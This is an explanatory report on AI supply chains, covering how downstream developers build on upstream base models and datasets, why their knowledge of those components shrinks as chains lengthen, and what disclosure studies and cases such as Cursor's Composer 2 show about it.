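# What a downstream AI developer can know about upstream components as supply chains lengthen

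## What is an AI supply chain, and what is there to know about it?

An AI supply chain is the network of models, datasets and other parts that go into an AI product, together with the organisations that supply them. Few AI products now come from a single organisation. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, and the app's developer adapts it using data from two unrelated hospitals. That makes four contributors, not counting those who provided the computing power or wrote the text on which the language model was first trained.

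Suppose a small company sells clinics a tool that turns a doctor's notes into a short summary for the patient's record. The company started with a general language model, its base model, which another firm had trained on a web corpus, a very large collection of text copied from websites. It then trained that model further on a dataset of notes and summaries from one hospital. The company is the downstream developer, the one nearest the finished product. The base model, the hospital dataset and the web corpus are its upstream components.

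Researchers have built real tools much like this one. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares how well five language models write the document a hospital issues when a patient leaves. It reports that Mistral-7B, a small model anyone can download, produced competitive results after further training. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a tool for telehealth clinicians in which the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the visit and a commercial language model writes the note from the transcript.

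### Ways of making one model from another

A model's weights are the numbers inside it, often billions of them, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples. The long first stage, on a huge dataset, is called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the stage that takes the most computing power. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and it needs far less data and computing power than starting again. The summariser's developer used it to turn a general model into a medical one.

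In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can gain the teacher's abilities without receiving any of its weights. Training on synthetic data, meaning artificially generated text, images or other material, is similar. A company short of real patient notes might use a large model to generate fictional ones and fine-tune on those. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them. Developers also quantise models, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

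How the upstream firm releases its model partly determines which of these routes are available. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run, alter or merge them. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it inputs and get outputs back. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets a customer own a customised model in a commercial sense without holding its weights.

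People disagree about which links make one model a derivative of another, and the answer can affect which licences and security warnings apply. The networking company Cisco published a *Model Provenance Constitution* in 2026 to define these links. It treats two models as related only if a causal chain connects their weights, and it counts fine-tuning, distillation, merging, quantisation and plain copying as links. A shared design is not enough. Llama-2 and Open LLaMA have the same architecture and the same way of splitting text into pieces, but their developers trained each from scratch, so they are unrelated by Cisco's definition. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 are also unrelated by this definition, despite their shared name.

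### Why developers stopped building everything themselves

In the early days of machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, usually collected the data, chose the model, trained it and tested it. According to Hopkins and colleagues, data was the first part of this work to move outside the organisation. Collecting, cleaning and labelling thousands or millions of examples is expensive, and researchers could avoid it by using open datasets such as WordNet (meanings of English words), MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs). Online libraries such as Kaggle gathered many more datasets. Labelling then became a service sold through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

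Training went the same way. As models grew, researchers looked for ways to get good results with less computing power. One was transfer learning, which reuses a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini made this reuse nearly universal, because one base model could be the starting point for a hiring tool, a shopping app or a note summariser. In *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) described the resulting choice for a new company, which could either pay for costly in-house development or build on what others had made. They thought most would build on others' work, partly because competitors who did so would raise the quality that customers expect.

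Hopkins and colleagues call the break-up of development into supply chains a sign of "the AI industry's healthy growth", since dividing the work cuts costs and lets each organisation specialise. This is their interpretation of the history, which they do not measure, but it fits the summariser reasonably well. The company never had to copy the web, and the hospital never had to employ anyone who can train a language model. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) agree in a later study of the industry, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, that specialisation improves efficiency, but add that it makes organisations depend on one another, so trouble at one supplier can spread to everyone who relies on it.

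### The chain as a graph

"Chain" suggests a single line, and real supply chains branch. Hopkins and colleagues therefore draw them as directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a component. An arrow from one component to another means that someone used the first to build the second. The summariser makes a small drawing:

web corpus → base model → summariser ← hospital dataset

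Two arrows end at the summariser, so it has two parents, the base model and the hospital dataset. The web corpus is the base model's parent and the summariser's grandparent. A component's ancestors are all the components from which a path of arrows leads to it. The summariser's ancestors are the base model, the hospital dataset and the web corpus, and it is a descendant of each. Each arrow along a path is one hop, so the hospital dataset is one hop up from the summariser and the web corpus is two. A complete drawing would also include any other arrows between ancestors, such as one from the web corpus to the hospital dataset if the dataset contained text from the corpus. The company might not know about such an arrow.

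In symbols, the supply chain is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of components and E the set of arrows. Hopkins and colleagues write h<sub>v</sub> for the operation that produces a component v from its parents. Call the web corpus w, the base model b, the hospital dataset d and the summariser s. Then

b = h<sub>b</sub>(w) and s = h<sub>s</sub>(b, d), so that s = h<sub>s</sub>(h<sub>b</sub>(w), d).

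The summariser's developer chooses h<sub>s</sub>, which covers how long to fine-tune, by what method, and on which of the hospital's notes. It has no control over h<sub>b</sub> or w and may never see either, but both are part of the finished product.

The developer also cannot simply work backwards from s. Different corpora and training methods could in principle produce models that behave the same way, so a model's behaviour is not enough to establish its history. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined.

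The notation also covers products whose parts all run while the product is in use. One of the paper's examples is a hiring tool in which software reads scanned documents and passes the result to a text extractor, which passes its output to a model that predicts a candidate's quality. The arrows can also form a loop, as when a language model writes articles, the articles go up on the web, and the model's owner collects them as training text for the next version.

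Real chains are longer than the summariser's, even when every step is public. Alibaba released a general model, Qwen2.5, and then trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text to make Qwen2.5-Math (*A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on 800,000 examples to distil its own much larger model, R1, into it. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The American chip-maker NVIDIA then trained this distilled model again, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems (Chen, Yang and colleagues, *AceReason-Nemotron*, 2025). NVIDIA also used R1 to filter the mathematics questions. R1 attempted each question up to eight times, and NVIDIA kept only the questions on which R1's majority answer was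 right, which left about 49,000.

AceReason-Nemotron-7B's parent is a DeepSeek model, its grandparent is an Alibaba model, and its great-grandparent is another Alibaba model. R1 is upstream of it twice, once as the teacher of its parent and once through the choice of AceReason's training questions. The number of hops back to R1 depends on how the chain is drawn. Giving the dataset of 800,000 examples its own node adds one hop compared with drawing an arrow directly from teacher to student.

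### Components and organisations

A second kind of graph has organisations as its nodes. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues map this kind, in which one organisation is upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI work, such as a model, a dataset, chips, cloud computing or money. Some links, such as partnerships and competition, have no direction.

The two graphs are connected. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier catalogue of datasets, models and applications, points out that a technical dependency creates a social one. Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on GPT-4, for example, so Microsoft relied on OpenAI. But neither graph can replace the other. The NVIDIA model's ancestry spans at least four models but only three companies. The summariser's developer may depend heavily on a cloud provider that contributed no model or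 data. That provider would appear in the graph of organisations but not in the graph of components.

Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, complain that the literature uses the term "AI supply chain" ambiguously, and propose a broader definition that includes physical infrastructure and electronic waste. Hopkins and colleagues include only models and datasets. The narrower graph matters most to a developer who wants to know what is inside its own product, though the names of the organisations are often the easiest part of it to find.

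### Six kinds of information

Even if the summariser's developer could get a true answer to any question about its base model, "Where does it come from?" would be too vague. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the model-analysis company VAIL, separates at least six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. The right-hand column gives example uses for the summariser.

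| Kind of information | What it covers | What the summariser's developer might want it for |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model | Knowing whose licence terms apply and whom to ask about a fault |
| Model-weight provenance | The earlier models, fine-tunes, distillations and merges behind the weights | Working out whether a flaw reported in some other model could also be in the summariser |
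| Data provenance | The sources and processing of the data for training and evaluation | Checking for patient records that nobody had permission to use, or for test notes that the model had already seen in training |
| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that produced synthetic data, labels, critiques or reward signals | Looking for another model's habits, such as leaving out the symptoms a patient does not have |
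| Operational control | Who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Knowing where patients' notes go, and who could change or withdraw the model |
| Behavioural characteristics | Observable similarities to other models | Gathering evidence about ancestry when the documents are missing |

A developer cannot reliably infer a model's starting weights or training data from the name of its publisher. Chang and colleagues examined the release documents of 46 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family and found that 27 began from Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own. Even those ten may have been trained on text generated by a Qwen model. Cisco cites a commercial example, Composer 2, which the coding-software company Cursor built partly on the open model Kimi 2.5.

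Operational control can just as easily be separate from the rest. If the summariser's developer downloads an open-weight model from a foreign publisher and runs it on its own machines, with no channel for updates, the publisher receives no patient notes and cannot alter the model, but whatever training left in the weights remains. If the developer instead uses a model hosted by a domestic firm, the firm receives the notes and can replace the model on its own schedule. A clinic worried about confidentiality should ask about hosting, and one worried about inherited faults should ask about weights, data and teacher models. Neither can rely on the publisher's nationality for an answer, though nationality does matter for sanctions and for which courts have jurisdiction.

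Weight provenance and the influence of other models are harder to separate than the table suggests. Under Cisco's definition, formal distillation creates a provenance link, but training on synthetic data alone does not. Yet DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning on a set of examples, so the student model's training looked much like training on synthetic data. A developer who asks a supplier only for its model's "provenance" could get an honest answer that omits a model with a large influence on the product.

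The answers also go out of date. Each new fine-tune, merge or quantised copy adds a link to the history of the weights. A change of host or a remote update adds no link, but it can still alter how a product behaves or whom it depends on.

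## Why does a developer know less as the chain grows?

A developer knows which components it builds with because it chose them, and it may have read something about what went into them. Its knowledge runs out further up the chain. Hopkins and colleagues express this in terms of the graph by supposing that the developer of a component v knows every ancestor within m hops of v and every arrow that joins two of those ancestors. If m = 1, the developer knows v's parents, and if m = 2, it also knows v's grandparents. Links among ancestors more than m hops away are "hidden interactions".

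This can overstate what the developer knows, because a company can know the names of two components without knowing that one contains part of the other.

### An overlap that nobody reports

Take the note summariser again, and suppose its developer knows only the two parents, the base model and the hospital dataset. The hospital had too few records that it could lawfully share, so it filled the gap with specimen notes and summaries from a public web corpus. The base model's maker had used the same corpus for pre-training. The true drawing is therefore

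web corpus → base model → summariser ← hospital dataset ← web corpus

where both ends are the same node. Hopkins and colleagues describe this case in general terms. They warn that the finished model may be overconfident on the shared data, and that its developer will not know to watch for the problem. One end of the unknown arrow, the hospital dataset, is within the developer's sight, so the example works only if a link counts as hidden whenever either end is out of sight. Their formal definition is narrower than that.

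The harm is easiest to see with invented numbers. The developer sets aside 1,000 of the hospital's cases as a test and takes care not to fine-tune on any of them. But 300 of them were in the web corpus, so the base model has already trained on them. If the summariser is right on 95% of those 300 and on 75% of the other 700, its test score is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%.

None of a clinic's patients were in the pre-training data, so the tool will be right 75% of the time for them. The developer expects 190 faulty summaries in every thousand, but the clinics will get 250. The test overstates accuracy by the share of test cases seen in pre-training multiplied by the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen cases, here 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. The developer cannot work out the share or the gap without knowing which test cases were in the corpus.

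The same error can lead a developer to choose the worse supplier. A rival base model with no overlap and a true accuracy of 78% would score three points lower on this test, although it would make fewer mistakes in the clinic.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Alibaba model two steps upstream of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. They gave it the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test of 500 mathematics problems. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, scored 3.8% and 2.4% on the same measures. The Qwen model completed almost none of the problems in two other sets, one of them newly released, so skill at guessing how such problems end cannot explain the difference.

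Several groups had already trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and found that even random or wrong rewards raised their MATH-500 scores. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic, which no corpus could have contained, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They attribute the earlier gains mainly to memorised problems. The groups that reported those gains were one hop from the Qwen model, and the problem was in its training data, one hop further up. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that the leading open work on this kind of training starts from models whose makers do not reveal their pre-training data.

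### Length and width

Hopkins and colleagues expect more hidden interactions in longer or more complex chains. A simple count separates the effect of a chain's length from that of its width.

If a supply chain is a single line of five ancestors, a developer who can see two hops upstream sees two of the five. If every component instead has three parents, five generations contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 ancestors, and the same developer sees 3 + 9 = 12 of them. The table gives these counts for supply chains of other shapes.

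| Generations of ancestors | One parent each | Two parents each | Three parents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| 3 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 12 of 363 (3%) |

If the chain has only two generations, this developer knows every ancestor, however many parents each component has. In a longer chain, each further generation divides the share of ancestors it knows by roughly the number of parents per component. The share of possible links it can check falls even faster. If the developer knows 12 of 363 ancestors, it can check only 66 of the 65,703 pairs for a connection.

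These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and they assume that no two components share an ancestor, although components in real chains do. DeepSeek's R1, for example, is upstream of the NVIDIA model by two routes. Suppose that all 243 components in the top generation of the widest tree are really one web corpus. That leaves 121 ancestors, so the developer's 12 are now a larger share of the total, at 10%. But the developer does not know that 81 apparently separate components all depend on the same corpus, which is a hidden interaction.

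The count also gives equal weight to every ancestor. A base model usually matters far more to a product than a small dataset used to filter another dataset, so a developer who knows about the 12 most important ancestors may know most of what it needs.

### What suppliers pass on

A sharp limit at m hops is a simplification. Suppose instead that each supplier passes on 80% of what it knows about its own component and those above it. After one hop 80% is left, after two hops 64%, and after four hops 41% (0.8<sup>4</sup>). This too is an illustration, and it assumes that each supplier leaves out a random fifth. If every supplier withheld the same fifth, such as the sources of its training data, nothing more would be lost after the first hop, but the developer would learn nothing about those sources. The information that arrives may also be distorted, as Hopkins and colleagues prove for explanations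 of a model's decisions.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study of British and EU regulation, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why the company that finally uses an AI system may not know about risks that arose upstream. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when somebody uses the combined system.

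A better contract could deal with the confidentiality, but it would do much less about an interaction like the summariser's overlap. The base model's maker and the hospital could each give the developer a truthful list of sources, but neither could warn of the overlap if it didn't know about the other. Someone would still have to compare the two lists, and then the texts themselves.

Developers often don't try to find out about upstream components. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Widder and Nafus that engineers tend to think important ethical responsibilities belong to someone else in the chain. A developer who believes the base model maker was responsible for checking the data has little reason to ask about it.

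### Working back from the finished model

When suppliers tell a developer little, examining the component itself may not fill the gap, because it is hard to tell which step in making an AI model caused a given behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues call a supply chain non-modular if two different sets of operations h, say (h<sub>s</sub>, h<sub>b</sub>) and (h′<sub>s</sub>, h′<sub>b</sub>), would give the final component the same behaviour. Suppose the summariser writes unusually short sentences. The base model's maker may have trained its model to be brief, or the developer's own fine-tuning on terse hospital notes may have had that effect. The summaries would look the same either way, so the developer cannot tell from them which step to change. This definition takes the graph as fixed. If the developer doesn't know the whole graph, different ancestors could also account for the same behaviour,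 which leaves even more possible histories.

If someone merges two models by averaging their weights, a downstream developer can't work out the original weights from the merged model alone. If one merged weight is 0.6, the original weights could have been 0.5 and 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0, or any other pair that adds up to 1.2.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds the same difficulty in what models produce. It describes the problem as "non-injective", a mathematical term for functions that can give the same output for different inputs. A generated sentence usually contains nothing that identifies the model that wrote it or the training examples behind it. Watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text, could help, but the paper considers them an open problem. When such text ends up in a dataset, the next developer usually can't tell where it came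 from.

A model's behaviour can still be strong evidence of its history. Without seeing the training data, Wu and colleagues found clear signs that it contained MATH-500. But they knew which text to test for, and the summariser's developer has no reason to suspect the specimen notes.

### Loops

A chain can also lengthen without anyone adding a supplier. Suppose clinics publish anonymised examples of the tool's summaries, a later web corpus includes them, and the base model's maker trains the model's next version on that corpus. When the summariser's developer moves to that version, the product's earlier output becomes part of its own supply chain.

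In a loop like this, as Cen and colleagues observe, nothing is clearly upstream or downstream of anything else. Giving each version its own node restores the order:

summariser 1 → web corpus 2 → base model 2 → summariser 2

The old summariser is now three hops above the new one, so a developer who can see only two hops up does not know it is there. Each further round adds three more generations. Hopkins and colleagues' examples of hidden interactions include a cycle too long for the developer to see.

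They also suggest that if many products built on one language model publish text, and the model's owner keeps retraining it on that text, everything these models write may become more alike. Text from many other sources might reduce the effect. They do not test either possibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives the hypothetical example of a fraudster who clones a bank customer's voice and contacts the bank more often than the customer does. A system that keeps learning from those calls may gradually start accepting the clone as real and rejecting the customer.

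Feedback loops are a normal part of AI development. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), which examines 48 open-source projects that together make up an AI system, describes deployed systems whose observations feed back into data collection and lead to further rounds of training. Cen and colleagues also say that feedback loops, such as using customers' data to improve upstream models, are common.

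### The accountability horizon

Two years before Hopkins and colleagues published their graphs, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described a similar limit in legal and business terms. They called it the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot see along its own supply chain. A company will generally know who it deals with directly, and perhaps who they deal with, but it may know nothing of the connections and data flows beyond them.

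The provider of a hosted model does not know everything its customers use it for, and the customers often do not know how the provider trained or tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess a system's risks, because nobody knows enough about both how it was made and how it is used.

Much of their explanation is commercial. The provider of a hosted model can sell access without letting customers examine anything. It typically offers smaller customers a non-negotiable standard contract, reserves the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaims responsibility for the consequences of its use. It also depends very little on any one customer, even one that may rely on it for a whole product. The summariser's developer would therefore have little bargaining power if it asked such a provider where the model's training data came from.

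Providers also have suppliers of their own. Some send data cleaning and labelling to contractors in countries where labour is cheaper and privacy law is weaker, so more companies contribute to the model that the customer never deals with. Outsiders cannot easily find the missing information. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents to map the industry, and they warn that such documents leave out private deals.

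Supply chains can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a service that detects a face in a video. Another company's service, which has its own suppliers, may then identify the person, and a further system may use the result to raise an alert. If no face appears, those companies aren't involved. A list of suppliers drawn up in advance would include companies that some uses don't involve, and would be out of date for other uses.

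Later papers have found the same limit in parts of a product that involve no training. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the accountability horizon to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's text arrives. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions but sees only its own. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) extends the concern to filters and other components that different parties place around a model. If the summariser ran on a hosted model bought through a reseller, both the reseller and the model's provider could have added instructions about medical content, and the developer might see only a summary that omits a drug dose.

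Cobbe and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues largely agree about the pattern but explain it differently. Hopkins and colleagues take m as given and work out its consequences. Cobbe and colleagues explain why m tends to be small, and most of the reasons they give are choices companies make for profit. Different contracts or laws could change those choices, but they could not make a blended model separable or reveal an overlap that no supplier has noticed.

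Hopkins and colleagues measure distance in components, while Cobbe and colleagues measure it in organisations, and one company may be responsible for several components in a row. The limit may also differ from path to path. For example, the summariser's developer might be able to follow an open-weight base model's documents several steps upstream and still learn nothing about the hospital's sources.

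Neither paper measured how far up the chain developers can see. Cobbe and colleagues argue from contracts, court rulings and the structure of the market, and they qualify the second step with "perhaps". The calculations above reasonably assume that a developer can see two hops up the chain, but these papers do not establish that this is true of the industry.

### Long chains in plain view

A developer knows less about upstream components when someone along the chain stops disclosing, and a longer chain gives more opportunities for that. If everyone discloses, a developer can trace even a long chain. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sets out the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The web pages in the model's training mix come from DCLM-Baseline, which is the highest-scoring tenth of DCLM-RefinedWeb after the removal of duplicates. DCLM-RefinedWeb is in turn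 a filtered version of a raw collection called DCLM-Pool. Counting the training mix as a component, that is four hops, and anyone can follow them in published documents. A company that builds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot trace that model's pre-training data nearly as far.

Common ownership should also help. Hopkins and colleagues say that when one organisation controls every component, its teams can deal with a problem internally, without the communication barriers between companies. Spreading control over several organisations also limits which problems a developer can repair. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes a hypothetical case in which a speech-to-text company updates the model that transcribes doctors' visits. The new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms in certain accents. Its transcripts go into patients' records, which another company's model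 uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Those estimates get worse, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may never have heard of the speech-to-text company.

If one firm owned everything in this hypothetical chain, it would know about every component and could test an update on the whole system before release. The hospitals, however, would see even less than before, because everything would happen inside one supplier. The paper adds that errors can be harder to isolate in tightly connected systems. It also describes how adding an independent records company between the model makers and the hospitals can help, because that company can observe both the models' behaviour and the clinical results, and so may notice a harmful change early.

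Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, tests both exceptions, because one institute built it and published the whole process. Ettinger and colleagues describe the release as including every stage, saved version, item of data and dependency. They had also written a tool to search the training data for benchmark questions, and had concentrated its use on the later stages of training the base model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) then searched the published data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the institute had reported scores. The copies were in a dataset for the reinforcement learning that followed base model training. The institute has since fixed the error.

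So an organisation with complete access to its own data had missed a direct overlap between its training and test sets. Openness let outsiders find the mistake, but a similar one in a closed model could go unnoticed for much longer.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pre-training data, and preparing that text for the search still took about two days on eight high-end processors. They found at least one reworded copy for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in another, CodeForces. None of the standard cleaning methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

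Overlap can also raise scores on questions that were not in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not improve on a related benchmark. The summariser's true accuracy could therefore be lower than 75%, because training on some of the hospital's specimen notes might have improved its results on the hospital's other notes without making it better with notes from other clinics.

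Even Olmo 3's history cannot be traced completely, because other companies' models wrote some of its training data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. The institute also wanted to use a mathematics dataset that Meta's Llama models had generated, but it came with licence restrictions, so Ettinger and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3 write a replacement. Anyone can download and read all this text, but not the data on which OpenAI and Alibaba trained the models that wrote it. For tasks about long documents, the institute used its own OLMo 2, so a reader can trace that data further back, to the raw web pages in DCLM-Pool.

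## How much do developers in practice know about what their models are built from?

The evidence on what developers can find out about the components upstream of them is mostly indirect. Researchers have studied what publishers record about open-weight models and what the largest suppliers disclose, and two committees of the US House of Representatives have questioned three companies about the models they use. The name of a parent model is often easy to find, and sometimes the grandparent's is too, but details of their training data usually aren't.

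### What publishers record about open-weight models

Most open-weight models are available from one website, Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and describe it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of all downloads.

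The site's automatic records gave the number of parameters, one of the simplest facts about a model, for only 23.6% of the 851,000 models. The researchers had to estimate most of the rest from file sizes. The records also often left out which other models a model came from and what data its developer had used. To fill those gaps, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to look up the details of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. These came to 2,875 different models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

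So a determined reader can recover some of the missing ancestry of popular models. Annotators did not check the other 848,000 models in the study, and a small company choosing a base model is unlikely to hire people to do this.

Training data is harder to find out about, because publishers often don't disclose it. The share of downloads going to models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025. That share could fall without any publisher becoming more secretive. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small text and image models such as Google's BERT, and developers have since moved to much larger models whose makers don't share the data. The effect on someone building a product today is the same, because the models people now want tend to have undisclosed data.

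Longpre and colleagues also found that a new layer of intermediaries has emerged between the makers of base models and their users, fine-tuning, quantising or repackaging other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads among models less than a year old in August 2025, with 16.4% to DeepSeek's 9.6%. A developer who gets a model from an intermediary adds a step to its supply chain, and the publisher listed on the model's page may not be the organisation that trained it.

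This also affects statistics about where models come from. When someone downloads a quantised copy of a Qwen model, the download can count towards whoever made the copy or towards Alibaba, which developed Qwen. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and use them for different purposes, but a download can count towards the original developer only if someone has recorded which model the copy was made from.

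More recent releases have not reversed the trend. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. The Allen Institute for AI showed with Olmo 3 that full disclosure is possible, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. But these are exceptions, and few commercial products are likely to be built on them.

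### What the largest suppliers disclose

Customers of hosted models depend even more on what the provider chooses to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mostly by academics, measures this by scoring the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company has made a particular piece of information public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models.

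| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents only |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index, with much new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the team's own research for six |

The averages rose and then fell most of the way back, but they are not directly comparable. The 2024 edition invited companies to publish information for scoring, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 edition replaced many of the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several harder to satisfy. It also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall from 58 to 41 must therefore come from the stricter test and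 the different group of companies.

Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025. Meta's score halved, taking it from first place in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions. Mistral's score fell by more than two-thirds. Changes to the indicators probably can't explain drops of that size, since Amazon's score fell by only two points and Anthropic's by five.

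Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern upstream resources, and 20 of those cover how the company acquired and processed its data and what the data contains. Companies disclose least overall in this part of the index, and they also differ most here. On the whole index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies that release their models' weights differ widely in how much else they disclose. Of the five companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although developers build on their models far more often. For instance, a developer who builds on NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B can learn from published papers which DeepSeek and Alibaba models it was built from, but will find much less about the data used to train them.

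A perfect score on the index would still leave large gaps. For each way of acquiring data, such as buying licences or collecting public web pages, a company has to name only its five largest sources. That would not tell the note summariser's developer whether the corpus included a few hundred specimen notes from one hospital. The developer most needs to know whether the training data overlaps with the tests, and Wan and colleagues found that no company discloses enough about this.

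The index measures only what is public. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, so the scores probably understate what the best-placed developers know. Small companies on standard contracts have to rely on roughly the public information that the index covers.

### Mapping suppliers from public documents

The organisations in a supply chain are often easier to identify than the ingredients, but even a very large search leaves much of that network poorly documented. Cen and colleagues began with 36 large model providers. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software ran Google searches, collected the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract every relationship they described. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations.

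More than half of the organisations on the map appear in only one or two records. When Cen and colleagues dropped these, 4,520 were left. They used only free public sources so that anyone could check the results, which ruled out commercial databases of company deals. They also note that press releases tend to emphasise good news and leave out risks.

Coverage is densest around the 36 starting companies. These don't include Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, or Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor. The map can therefore include a link between those two only if a search for another company happens to find it. While neither company had mentioned the link publicly, no search of public documents could have found it.

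### Cursor and the Kimi models

Anysphere released Composer 2, a new model for its coding tool Cursor, on 19 March 2026. Cursor already had more than a million daily users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and attributed its improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", but did not name the base model.

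Continued pre-training means further pre-training of an existing model, so an expert reader could work out that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but not whose it was.

Users soon spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and that its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a post on 20 March, reproduced by Dataconomy, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the base. In a statement the same day, quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

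So a third organisation stood between the two, and a customer worried about where its code was going would want to know about it.

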